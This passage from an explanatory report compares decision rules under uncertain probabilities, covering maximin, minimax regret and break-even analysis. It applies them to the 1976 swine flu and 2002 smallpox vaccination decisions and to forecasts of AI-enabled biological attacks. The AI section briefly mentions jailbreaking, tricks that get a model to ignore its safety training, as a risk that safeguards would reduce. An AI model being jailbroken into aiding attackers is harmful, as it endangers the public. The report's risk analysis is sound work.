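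The effect reverses if the ambiguity is about the treatment. Suppose the patient certainly has a different disease, and will lose 2 units if it isn't treated. An operation would cure it, but he would lose 10 units if the operation failed, and the failure rate is equally likely to be 2% or 30%. The average loss from operating is 1.6 units, so a doctor who is neutral about ambiguity operates. If she instead squares the average loss at each failure rate and then averages the squares, she gets 4.52 for operating and 4 for leaving him alone, so she leaves him alone. In both cases she prefers the option whose result depends less on the unknown probability. A developer who doesn't know how likely an attack is, or whether a safeguard would stop one, faces both kinds of ambiguity, so aversion to ambiguity could make the developer either more or less likely to use the safeguard.

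Ambiguity aversion does not necessarily lead to more testing either. Sevim and Felder find that when the diagnosis is ambiguous, ambiguity aversion lowers both testing thresholds. The doctor starts testing at a lower probability, but she also starts treating without a test at a lower one, so the range in which she tests may become wider or narrower. Some people also dislike not knowing what a test will show, which makes them less willing to be tested. Hoy and colleagues, whose work Sevim and Felder cite, use that dislike to explain why few people take genetic tests.

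Critics call ambiguity aversion a bias because it makes people accept worse average results to avoid unknown probabilities. Sevim and Felder report a narrower objection from the economist Marc Fleurbaey, that public regulators should not let their own anxiety about uncertainty affect their decisions. A private doctor may be cautious on behalf of a patient who wants her to be, but an agency that writes guidelines is making decisions about other people's money and health. Gilboa and Marinacci reply that when nobody knows the true probabilities, a decision-maker is right to be wary of beliefs she chose somewhat arbitrarily. Their reply is strongest when the weights are arbitrary. If she has good evidence that the two studies are equally likely to apply, squaring the losses only makes her results worse on average.

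### Planning for the worst case

A doctor who uses the maximin rule compares the worst average result of each option. The patient's worst average loss is 1 unit with treatment and 3 units without it, so she treats. *Diagnostic and Therapeutic ambiguity under maxmin expected utility*, a companion note to the paper by Berger and colleagues, presents maximin as an extreme form of ambiguity aversion. When the diagnosis is ambiguous, the doctor acts as if the highest probability in the range were correct.

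But she then disregards everything else she knows. She would treat a patient whose range was 0.1% to 11%, even if the 11% came from a study of nine people and the 0.1% from a study of 90,000. Anyone who could get a frightening number accepted as the top of the range would determine her decision. Maximin doesn't always favour precaution, either. In the operation example, she would assume a 30% failure rate and refuse to operate.

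One argument for this rule is that it keeps the patient's average loss to 1 unit or less, as long as the true probability is within the range. This limit has some value when a bad result would be irreversible, but it may not hold if the range is wrong.

There are also less extreme versions. *Diagnostic and Therapeutic ambiguity under maxmin expected utility* describes one in which the doctor acts on a mixture of the two ends of the range:

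q = α × highest probability + (1 − α) × lowest probability

The number α, from 0 to 1, measures her aversion to ambiguity. For this patient, q exceeds the 10% threshold if α is more than 0.29. In another version, she mixes the highest probability with her average probability. With an average of 5%, she would treat if α were more than 0.2.

q combines the evidence with the doctor's attitude to ambiguity, so the 21.6% it gives when α is 0.7 is not an estimate of the probability. An analyst should therefore report the range and let the officials choose α.

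### Minimizing the largest regret

Rothblum and Yona chose thresholds that minimized the largest possible regret, and the economist Charles Manski applies the same rule to single patients and whole populations. Regret here is the loss from a mistake. For this patient, it is at most 0.8 if the doctor treats and at most 2 if she doesn't, so she treats. For a single patient, the rule means treating whenever the midpoint of the probability range is above the threshold.

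Maximin and minimax regret often agree, but they would disagree if the range were 2% to 12%. The worst average loss without treatment would then be 1.2, so a doctor using maximin would still treat. But not treating could be worse than treating by at most 0.2, while treating could be worse than not treating by 0.8, so a doctor using minimax regret would not treat. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, prefers minimax regret because regret measures how far a decision could fall short of the best one available.

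If there are many such patients, she can reduce the largest regret further by treating only some of them, chosen at random. Manski's formula for the share to treat is

(highest probability − threshold) / (highest probability − lowest probability)

This gives 20/28, or about 71%. The table shows the avoidable loss for 1,000 patients who all have the same unknown probability of disease.

| Policy | Avoidable loss if the probability is 2% | Avoidable loss if the probability is 30% |
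|---|---|---|
| Treat everybody | 800 | 0 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 2,000 |
| Treat 714 at random | 571 | 572 |

Manski compares this to buying several assets because you don't know which will do well. Leaving some patients untreated also produces evidence about which study is right. About 6 of the 286 untreated patients would turn out to have the disease if the general practice study were right, and about 86 if the hospital study were, so the doctor would soon know how to treat the next 1,000. Manski calls this adaptive diversification and suggests that central health systems, such as Britain's National Health Service, could use it.

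He has found that the proposal is controversial because it gives identical patients different treatment. He replies that they are treated equally beforehand, since each has the same chance of getting the treatment, but accepts that they are not treated equally afterwards. Splitting also requires many separate cases. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has only one case, so it can't split the decision.

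Like maximin, minimax regret has the weakness that the decision depends entirely on the ends of the range. If the top of this patient's range were 17% instead of 30%, the doctor would not treat him, even if the most likely probability hadn't changed. Someone without credible weights has little else to go on, but she can at least report how far the top would have to fall to change the decision (here, below 18%).

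Doctors often see a single risk estimate rather than a range, and commonly treat it as exact. One American guideline, for instance, recommended considering preventive drugs for women whose predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer was above 1.66%. Dominitz and Manski (2025) study this practice in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*. Like Rothblum and Yona, they find that the best threshold may be different when the model is wrong. In many of the cases they computed, a planner who knew that risk never falls as a patient characteristic rises could bring the largest regret close to zero by choosing the threshold well.

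The next table compares the rules in three situations. The row for ambiguity aversion uses squared losses.

| Rule | 2% or 30%, equally likely | 2% or 30%, with 2% four times as likely | 2% or 12%, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Treat | Do not treat | Do not treat |
| Ambiguity aversion | Treat | Treat | Do not treat |
| Maximin | Treat | Treat | Treat |
| Minimax regret, one patient | Treat | Treat | Do not treat |
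| Minimax regret, many patients | Treat 71% | Treat 71% | Treat 20% |

For the patient in the first column, the doctor doesn't need to decide which rule is right, because every rule that applies to a single patient leads to treatment. She does need to decide for the patient in the second column, because she would leave him untreated only under expected utility.

### Break-even analysis

Manski points out that the doctor doesn't need to know the exact probability to make the best choice, only whether it is above or below the threshold. An analyst can therefore first calculate the break-even probability, at which a measure's expected benefit equals its cost, and then ask whether the real probability is plausibly higher. This break-even analysis suits threats with no record to estimate from, such as a smallpox attack or an attack that used AI.

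American regulators have official guidance on the method in Circular A-4, which tells federal agencies how to analyse the costs and benefits of new rules. When an agency can't put a figure on an important benefit, the 2003 version recommends a threshold or break-even analysis, which works out how small the benefit could be before the rule was no longer worth its cost. The White House's Office of Management and Budget replaced that version in 2023, but *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the office rescinded the replacement in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text.

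The Department of Homeland Security has used break-even analysis for rules meant to prevent terrorism. For example, suppose a hypothetical security rule would prevent a quarter of attacks of a certain kind, each of which would do $50 billion of damage. If the rule costs $50 million a year, the break-even probability is $50 million divided by a quarter of $50 billion, or 0.4% a year. Suppose experts agree only that the annual probability of an attack without the rule is between 0.1% and 1%. Whether this range settles the decision depends on the rule's cost.

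| Yearly cost of the rule | Break-even annual probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.08% | Adopt the rule |
| $50 million | 0.4% | Not settled |
| $200 million | 1.6% | Reject the rule |

At $10 million, the whole range is above the break-even probability, and at $200 million the whole range is below it. In both cases, officials who disagree by a factor of ten about the threat should still agree about the rule. They would also agree whichever of the decision rules they used, because both ends of the range and a weighted average of it are on the same side of the break-even probability.

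An agency can instead report how much the rule would have to reduce the probability. For the $50 million rule, the required reduction is 0.1 percentage points a year. This figure is correct but easy to misuse. An official who thinks the annual chance of an attack is 0.2% may approve the rule because 0.2% is higher than 0.1%. But the rule prevents only a quarter of attacks, so it would reduce the chance by 0.05 percentage points, half the required reduction.

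When the range includes the break-even probability, as it does at $50 million, the analysis can't settle the decision. The same is true of the patient with a range of 2% to 30% and a threshold of 10%. Acting whenever the probability could plausibly be above the threshold amounts to using maximin, because the decision then depends only on the top of the range. Someone who opposed the measure could just as easily argue against acting because the probability could plausibly be below the threshold.

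Officials in that position can look for evidence that would narrow the range, or for a cheaper measure with a lower break-even probability. Otherwise they have to choose one of the other decision rules and defend it. Even then, break-even analysis narrows their disagreement, because they only have to agree on whether the annual chance of an attack is above 0.4%, not on whether it is 0.6% or 0.9%.

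The break-even probability may itself be a range. If the doctor thinks the benefit of treatment is between 4 and 19 times its harm, her threshold is somewhere between 5% and 20%. Knowing that the patient's probability of disease is at least 12% would be enough to justify treatment if the doctor's threshold were 10%, but not if it could be as high as 20%.

Calculating the threshold first also risks the kind of bias that Levy and Hershey found, because an expert who is asked whether 0.4% is plausible knows which decision her answer will support. She should write down her range before anyone tells her the threshold.

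## Two vaccination programmes against a threat of unknown probability

In 1976 and 2002, the American government had to decide whether to vaccinate healthy people against an epidemic that might never come. The first threat was a new strain of influenza, and the second was a terrorist attack with smallpox. Both decisions resembled a doctor's decision about whether to treat, because the vaccine would help if the threat was real and could only do harm if it wasn't. But neither threat had a usable base rate, meaning a frequency in past cases from which to estimate its probability. In 1976 officials acted without stating a probability or a threshold. In 2003 researchers published thresholds for smallpox vaccination, but the government never published a probability to compare with them.

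### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, began to fall ill, and one died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in the dead man and three others. Scientists believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 20 million people, 500,000 of them in the United States. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the health secretary who took office in 1977, reconstructs what happened next from official files and interviews.

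The evidence that a pandemic was coming was mixed. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus from one another, and people under 50 had no natural protection against it. People had also lacked protection against the viruses that caused the 1957 and 1968 pandemics. But only about a dozen men had fallen ill, and by March nobody had found the virus spreading between people anywhere else. Experts had never seen a new strain spread between people in one place and nowhere else, so they had no record of how often such an outbreak led to a pandemic.

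The government's advisory committee on immunization met on 10 March. Most of those present seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, though the virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought one very likely. They saw these figures as personal judgement rather than science, and didn't discuss them. The table shows how the description of the danger changed over the next two weeks.

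| Date | Who | Likelihood of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most of the advisers, privately | 2–20% |
| 13 March | David Sencer, director of the CDC, in a memorandum | "strong possibility" |
| 15 March | James Dickson, a health official, when the health secretary asked for the probability | "unknown" |
| 15 March | David Mathews, the health secretary, to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans" |
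| 24 March | President Ford, to the press | "very real possibility" |

The virus could repeat 1918 only if it both spread widely and proved unusually deadly, and few of the advisers expected it to be that deadly. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a 2% chance of a 2% chance (1 in 2,500) is very small. In his note, Mathews treated both the spread and the deadliness as certain. That looks like value-induced bias, but Neustadt and Fineberg couldn't tell whether Sencer had alarmed him, he hadn't thought it through, or he wanted to impress the budget director.

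Some of the advisers also had their own reasons to want a programme. Kilbourne hoped to show the country the value of preventive medicine, and Reuel Stallones, the dean of a school of public health, saw a chance to raise the standing of epidemiology.

Nobody named an action threshold, but the participants' reasoning implies one. Stallones described the choice as a four-cell table, with or without a programme and with or without a pandemic. In his view, public health suffered only if a pandemic came and there was no programme. That sets the harm of needless vaccination (H) at zero, so the threshold, H/(H + B), is also zero, and any probability above zero is high enough to act on. Mathews reasoned similarly. He took "unknown" to mean more than zero, and thought that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that a chance of 2% or 5% had been too low to act on.

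With a threshold of zero, officials had no need to estimate the probability of the threat. But needless vaccination does some harm, and they had more than one action to choose from.

### One decision or two

In his memorandum, Sencer asked the government to make a single decision to buy enough vaccine for everyone and vaccinate the whole population. The deadline for making the vaccine was real. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, explain that manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilized hens' eggs and had just finished the year's production. If they slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did at that point, they could not start again for several months.

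Vaccination could not begin before the summer. Russell Alexander, a committee member who was wary of injecting 200 million people, asked what evidence would lead the government to store the vaccine instead of using it. The committee never answered him. CDC staff argued against waiting because a vaccinated person takes two weeks to become immune and air passengers could spread the virus across the country too quickly. At the White House, deputy budget director Paul O'Neill saw no reason to make the president decide twice.

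Making the vaccine and injecting it should have had different thresholds. Making it would take about $100 million of a $134 million budget but would injure nobody. Injecting it would expose tens of millions of people to side effects. Officials would also have six more months of evidence before the injections had to start. Suppose the probability of a pandemic was 10% in March, and a virus about to cause one had a 70% chance of turning up somewhere else by October. If no such virus had turned up by then, the probability of a pandemic would have fallen to about 3%.

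The 70% is invented, but the example shows that by leaving the probability "unknown", officials gave up having a number they could later lower. Ford announced on 24 March that he wanted enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child in the United States". By the summer there was still no second outbreak. Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that Ford had no grounds to reconsider as long as his advisers kept telling him that a pandemic was possible and that they didn't know its probability.

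### The experts' number

Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) published a probability of an epidemic on 30 September, the day before vaccinations began. They had surveyed experts, including some of the government's advisers, by the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates anonymously and usually revise them after seeing the group's answers. They calculated the costs and benefits of vaccination using an epidemic probability of 10%. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, the scientists took part as a favour to a colleague and resented having to quantify their judgements.

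With an estimate of the probability of an epidemic, Schoenbaum and colleagues could compare programmes. They estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. They assumed that buying and giving the vaccine would cost $1 for each person in the target population, or $213 million for 213 million people. A perfect vaccine that everybody accepted would therefore break even if the probability of an epidemic was about 3.6%. If half the population accepted the vaccine and it protected 70% of them, the break-even probability would be about 10%, the same as the survey's estimate.

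Those last two percentages are only illustrative. The result of the published analysis also depended heavily on how many people accepted the vaccine. Schoenbaum and colleagues found that offering it to everybody would not produce the greatest net benefit, and that a programme for adults aged 25 and over would be worth its cost if more than 59% of them accepted. In a Gallup poll at the end of August, only 53% of Americans said they intended to be vaccinated. The programme eventually reached just over 40 million people, fewer than 30% of adults. By this standard it was not worth its cost, even if the chance of an epidemic really was 10%.

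### How the programme ended

On 11 October three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after injections at the same clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. Donald Millar, who ran the programme at the CDC, pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on any given day, so some were bound to die just after an injection. Investigators found no connection with the vaccine, and the states resumed vaccination.

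A second, more serious problem emerged in November, when doctors in Minnesota began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal, in people who had recently had the vaccine. Later figures suggested that vaccination had raised the risk of the syndrome about elevenfold, to 1 in 105,000, with a 1 in 2 million risk of death. At those rates, about 380 of the 40 million people vaccinated would have developed the syndrome and about 20 would have died.

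Officials suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed mass vaccination. They stopped because they could not describe the new risk on consent forms until they knew how large it was, and they did not weigh that risk against the chance of a pandemic.

A rough comparison would have been possible once the figures were available. Suppose a fairly mild pandemic would kill 1 person in 10,000, and the vaccine would prevent 70% of those deaths. If the vaccine kills 1 in 2 million recipients, it saves lives on average when the probability of a pandemic is above about 0.7%. On these assumptions, vaccination was justified at any probability most advisers had in mind in March. By December, after ten months without another outbreak, the probability may well have been below 0.7%.

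No pandemic came, but if the chance really was 10%, that was the likely outcome anyway.

### Two remedies and a defence

In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest improving such decisions by splitting the question into parts, such as how likely the virus is to spread and how severe it would be, and asking experts for a probability for each. The answers would be subjective, but two experts who gave different numbers would have to explain why. Neustadt and Fineberg expected resistance. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of having refused to give Mathews and Ford a number.

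The other remedy is to answer Alexander's question in advance, by stating what evidence would change the plan and what the new plan would be. The government could have made the vaccine and announced that injections would start after a second outbreak of a given size. Reluctant experts can more easily agree to such a rule because it doesn't require them to state an explicit probability. But whoever chooses the size of the outbreak still has to judge how much more likely a pandemic would be after an outbreak that large.

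How fast the country could have responded also matters. Officials in sceptical states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months of a new outbreak. If the CDC staff were right about air travel, even two months might have been too long. The outbreak that triggered vaccination would have had to be small enough to allow for the delay.

The new administration removed Sencer from his post in 1977. Nearly thirty years later, he and Millar defended the decision to vaccinate, saying that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They argue that the programme directly cost $137 million, while the cost of a pandemic could have been astronomical. They also repeat the concern that the virus could have spread faster than anyone could organize vaccination.

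This is a good argument for a low threshold, but not for leaving the probability unstated. Sencer could have told Mathews "perhaps 10%" and still recommended action. The argument also does not explain why the government had to commit in March to using the vaccine as well as making it. Sencer and Millar themselves accept that the decision to begin vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix is open to serious question. They agree with Walter Dowdle, who had led the CDC's laboratory work on the virus, that assessing a risk and managing it are separate functions, and add that policymakers must understand both.

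Their memory of one important point doesn't match the documents. They write that the CDC deliberately played down the comparison with the 1918 pandemic in its presentation, but the memorandum Sencer wrote and took to Washington gave that pandemic's American death toll among its opening facts.

### Smallpox, 2002–03

Smallpox had been eradicated by 2002, but after the terrorist attacks of 2001 American officials worried that somebody might use the virus as a weapon. On 13 December 2002 the government announced that it would offer vaccination first to about 500,000 health workers, then to as many as 10 million people in health care and the emergency services, and finally to members of the public who insisted on it.

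In June the government's advisers on immunization had recommended vaccinating no more than 20,000 people. Their chairman, John Modlin, explained that officials had told the committee the risk of an attack was low but not zero. "We obviously can't put a number on that," he said, according to *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*, a chapter of an Institute of Medicine review. In October the committee raised its figure to 500,000 because each of about 5,100 hospitals might need to vaccinate 100 people, a calculation that did not depend on the likelihood of an attack.

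Bozzette, Boer and colleagues (2003), in *A model for a smallpox-vaccination policy*, worked out how likely an attack would have to be for vaccination to save lives. They used the ordinary treatment threshold, with deaths as the unit:

threshold = deaths from vaccination / (deaths from vaccination + net lives saved if there is an attack)

They estimated that vaccinating health workers nationwide would cause 25 deaths. The number of lives it would save depended on the attack. The table gives their figures for two of the attacks they modelled. The probability covers five years, and the last column gives the yearly equivalent.

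| Attack | Net lives saved | Calculation | Threshold over five years | Threshold per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a building | 87 | 25/(25 + 87) | 22% | About 5% |
| Largest airport attack | 10,828 | 25/(25 + 10,828) | 0.2% | About 0.05% |

The threshold for the building attack is about a hundred times as high as the one for the airport attack, although the vaccine, the workers and the 25 vaccine deaths are the same. A mistake about the vaccine's safety would have mattered much less, because both thresholds would only double if the vaccine killed 50 health workers instead of 25.

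Officials could not know which kind of attack to expect, so to use these results they would also have needed to estimate the probability that an attack would be the airport attack. Suppose the only possible attacks were these two. If 1 attack in 100 were the airport attack, vaccination would save an average of about 194 lives per attack, and the threshold for an attack of either kind would be about 11%. If it were 1 in 10, vaccination would save an average of about 1,160 lives, and the threshold would be about 2%. Two officials who had the same values and agreed that the chance of an attack was 5% could therefore still disagree about vaccination.

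This is a difficulty for the rule that experts should supply the probability and leave the threshold to the people who decide. Experts are also needed to estimate the likely size of an attack, but in this formula the size affects only the threshold. Officials who set the threshold by themselves would be guessing the size.

### Thresholds for individuals

Vaccination was voluntary, so each health worker had a decision to make as well. Meltzer (2003), in *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination*, compared one person's risk of catching smallpox with their risk of a serious reaction to the vaccine. The two are equal when the probability of an attack is

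chance of a serious reaction / (chance of exposure in an attack × chance of infection if exposed × effectiveness of the vaccine)

Meltzer assumed that 1,000 people would catch smallpox before the authorities detected an attack, that 1 in 100,000 vaccinated people would have a serious reaction, and that the vaccine was 98% effective. A member of a team sent to investigate an outbreak might have a 1 in 2.5 chance of exposure and, with protective clothing, a 40% chance of infection if exposed. Multiplying these two probabilities together and then by 98% gives about 16%, and dividing 1 in 100,000 by that gives a threshold of about 1 in 16,000. The table applies the same formula to other people. Meltzer rounds some of the results.

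| Person | Chance of exposure in an attack | Threshold probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Any American | 1 in 280,000 | None: not worthwhile even if an attack is certain |
| Resident of a city of 9 million that is sure to be the target | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 11 |
| Health worker, low exposure | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 70 |
| Health worker, high exposure | 1 in 100 | 1 in 700 |
| Investigator, lower exposure | 1 in 5 | 1 in 8,000 |
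| Investigator, higher exposure | 1 in 2.5 | 1 in 16,000 |

For an ordinary American, the risk of a serious reaction to the vaccine was greater than the risk of being among the first 1,000 cases, even if an attack that year was certain. People could also wait, because vaccination within a few days of exposure still gives good protection.

Meltzer estimated that emergency-room staff in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania would have roughly a 1 in 650 chance of meeting an infectious patient if an attack struck those states. His formula then gives them a threshold of about 1%. This figure depends heavily on his assumption that a serious reaction to the vaccine is as bad as a case of smallpox, although smallpox may kill 30% of unvaccinated patients. If a worker considered one case of smallpox as bad as 35 serious reactions, a ratio Meltzer also tried, the threshold would fall to about 0.03%.

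The other assumption was the rate of serious reactions. As with swine flu, doctors discovered some of the harm only after vaccination had begun. About 1 person in 10,000 developed heart inflammation after being vaccinated. A worker who considered this inflammation as bad as smallpox would have a threshold of about 9%.

The formula also leaves out the benefit to other people. Some workers might accept vaccination at a lower probability because it would protect their families and patients. Meltzer suggests they could allow for this by giving a case of smallpox more weight.

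### A probability that nobody explained

By the end of 2004 fewer than 40,000 people had accepted the vaccine, about 8% of the target for the first phase alone. In *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), the Institute of Medicine committee that advised the CDC throughout the programme looked for the reasons for the low uptake. It did not judge whether the policy was right, because that was outside its remit.

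In surveys before the programme started, most health workers had supported limited vaccination and were willing to be vaccinated themselves. But the government never fully explained why it thought vaccination was necessary or how it had arrived at the numbers. Officials said repeatedly that they had no information about an imminent attack, yet asked states to finish the first phase within 30 days. The president of one large hospital system told the committee that his staff suspected there was evidence of a more serious threat that nobody was sharing with them. The heart problems and the lack of a plan to compensate injured workers also put people off.

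Unlike in 1976, some of the evidence about the threat may have been secret. But the Institute of Medicine committee found that officials did not even say openly how uncertain they were. In 2003 American inspectors in Iraq found no evidence of smallpox. The government neither revised nor repeated its assessment of the threat, and the committee asked how the decision could stay the same when the evidence had apparently changed. In June 2003 the government's immunization advisers recommended not extending vaccination beyond the first group of workers, but the CDC said it would continue.

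One university hospital system did what Neustadt and Fineberg had recommended in 1978. Without estimating a probability, it declined to vaccinate anyone in advance and listed three events that would change that decision: a case of smallpox anywhere in the world, official information about a serious risk, or the discovery of smallpox stocks outside the two approved laboratories. The national programme had no such list and no planned pause to review its assumptions.

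The programme also did harm that neither set of thresholds included. In a March 2003 survey, 79% of local health agencies reported that smallpox work had set back their other preparations for bioterrorism. Some delayed childhood vaccinations, and one county was short of staff for a tuberculosis outbreak. The committee couldn't say whether the country was better prepared for smallpox at the end, because nobody had measured its preparedness.

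People could still use the published thresholds to make some decisions without secret information. An investigator with a threshold of 1 in 16,000 should accept the vaccine unless she thinks an attack is extremely unlikely. On Meltzer's main assumptions, most members of the public should refuse it however likely they think an attack is. This second conclusion is less certain, because an ordinary American's threshold falls to about 1 in 1,200 if an attack would infect 100,000 people before anyone noticed and one case of smallpox is as bad as 35 reactions to the vaccine.

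The government wanted to vaccinate health workers first, but the thresholds for them did not settle whether it should. These thresholds ranged from 0.2% to 22% over five years in one model and from 0.03% to 9% in the other, depending on the attack and how much the worker feared each outcome. "Low but not zero" could mean a probability above or below any of those figures. Officials who had seen the intelligence could have compared their own estimate with the thresholds, but the committee knew of no evidence that they had carefully weighed the options.

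## How well the probability of an AI-enabled biological attack can be estimated

In 2002 the chairman of the US government's immunization advisory committee said the committee couldn't quantify the risk of a smallpox attack. Since 2025 researchers have estimated the probability that somebody will start an epidemic with help from AI. Some asked experts for this probability directly, and others split an attack into steps, estimated the probability of each step and multiplied them. Both kinds of estimate rest mostly on judgement, because there are no past attacks of this kind to count.

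### Asking experts for the probability

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. They estimated how likely humans were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that likelihood would change if AI reached certain abilities or if companies and governments adopted certain safeguards.

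| Situation | Median expert's probability for the year |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers.

In the second and third rows, the median is slightly lower for a model that enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus than for one that had only done well on a test, even though the former would seem far more dangerous. The gap is small and may be noise, but it suggests that the experts did not derive these figures from a single consistent picture of the risk.

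Under the safeguards in the last row, AI companies would keep their models' weights private and make the models resistant to jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training), and the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts estimated that these measures together would cut the risk added by AI from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1, a reduction of about nine-tenths. This is a forecast, since nobody has measured the effect, and it doesn't show how much of the reduction would come from the AI companies.

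The medians also hide a lot of disagreement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a later Institute survey of 77 people, with a similar question and the same median of 0.3%. A quarter of the respondents answered 0.005% or less, and a quarter answered 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so even if the 0.3% were accurate, it would not be the probability of an attack.

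An expected-value calculation needs the average answer, which can be well above the median when answers vary this much. A single answer of 20% would raise an average of 0.3% to about 0.55% but would hardly change the median.

Williams describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which two groups disagreed widely about the chance that pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate among seven experts on biological risk was 1.01%, more than eighty times the median of 0.012% among 77 superforecasters. The organizers had recruited some of the experts through groups that work on existential risk, so the experts were probably more worried than most people in their field. The two groups gave fairly similar answers to questions about particular routes to disaster, such as a laboratory leak or the use of a biological weapon. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have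 connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes, or that the experts had other routes in mind.

In a 2026 survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI, according to Alsumaria's *الخبراء في حيرة بسبب مرض مميت يصممه الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The experts gave a 12% chance that AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm would cause a catastrophe by 2030, and more than 20% if nobody tried to reduce the risk. The 12% is roughly 3% a year, ten times the median in the Institute's surveys. But the category includes weapons that aren't biological, and $100 billion of damage counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

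### Multiplying out the steps

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) estimated the risk by breaking it into parts. His model covers only individuals and very small groups who make a virus to start an epidemic, and he counts only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people.

He begins with three groups of people, then estimates what share of each could do the laboratory work, what share would get past the other practical obstacles, and what share would want to try in a given year. The table gives his central estimates without AI assistance. The fourth and sixth rows show the products of these estimates.

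| | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Would get past other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People who could succeed | 20,100 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
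| Expected attempts per year | 0.0060 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |

The last row adds up to about 0.008 attempts a year, or one every 120 years. Righetti assumes that one attempt in five would start an epidemic, which gives an annual probability of 0.16%. His own figure, from a simulation that allows for uncertainty in every number, is 0.15%. (His tables label the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his totals make sense only if it is the share who would not be.)

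Multiplying the probability by a sixth estimate, the number of people an epidemic would kill, gives the expected deaths. Under the medical method, the estimated death toll would instead be used to set the threshold.

Righetti then supposes that AI passes two tests. In one, a randomized trial shows that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus from 1% to 11%. In the other, a panel of security experts judges that AI has helped graduates produce a satisfactory plan for an attack. He assumes that such an AI would also double the PhD biologists' success rate and raise other people's to 1%. Under these assumptions, the annual probability of an epidemic rises to about 1%.

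He also doubles the share of graduates and other people who would try an attack, because more people may be tempted if an attack is more likely to work. Without that change, the central estimates multiply to about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Nearly half of the increase in risk therefore comes from a guess about motivation, which no laboratory trial can test.

His 90% range runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI, and from 0.15% to about 13% with it. If the true figure is as likely to be three times the middle value as a third of it, and likewise for other multiples, the averages are about 0.35% without AI and 2.6% with it, more than twice his headline figures.

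Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own numbers. Their medians were 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. In several cases, two reviewers gave 90% ranges that didn't overlap. Their answers on whether a release would start an epidemic fell into two clusters, so no single middle value represents them well. Righetti gave little weight to that part of the survey, and says he relied heavily on private conversations with experts for his figure of one in five.

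Righetti, his reviewers and the Institute's experts all estimated the risk without AI's help at between 0.1% and 0.3%, but their agreement is only limited evidence that the range is right. The reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning before they answered, and the Institute had chosen the five superforecasters for the quality of their answers to its own survey. The estimates also cover different events, since the Institute's includes epidemics from any human cause and Righetti's includes only those that a lone attacker starts.

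GovAI has also published two sets of results. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the web summary of the same report, says that Righetti expects AI to raise the probability from 0.1% to 0.6%, but in the full report those figures are the reviewers' medians. The summary also values each death at about $12 million, compared with $8.75 million in the full report, so it probably describes a different draft. The full report cites work from September 2025, but the summary is undated, so it is unclear which is newer. The full report's estimates of 0.15% and 1% are better to cite because readers can trace how Righetti got them. The differences between the two sets of probabilities are small compared with his ranges.

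### What could show that an estimate is wrong

Researchers found the error in the old heart-risk equations by counting heart attacks, but nobody can check estimates of epidemic risk that way. Suppose one expert puts the annual probability at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. Ten years without an epidemic would have a 97% chance if the first is right and an 86% chance if the second is right, so a quiet decade would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. Even fifty quiet years would be less than twice as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one.

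Past forecasts of terrorism have the same problem. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. That forecast could not have been clearly wrong, whether or not an attack occurred.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that people who estimate the risk of cyberattacks can consult decades of records of software flaws and breaches, whereas experts on biological risk have to reason about attacks that have not occurred. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) concludes that nobody can calculate risk directly from what an AI model can do, and proposes using expert panels to get from capabilities to risk estimates. It adds a second panel of AI models simulating experts. That might be an inexpensive way to explore a risk model's assumptions, but it doesn't supply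 the missing record of attacks.

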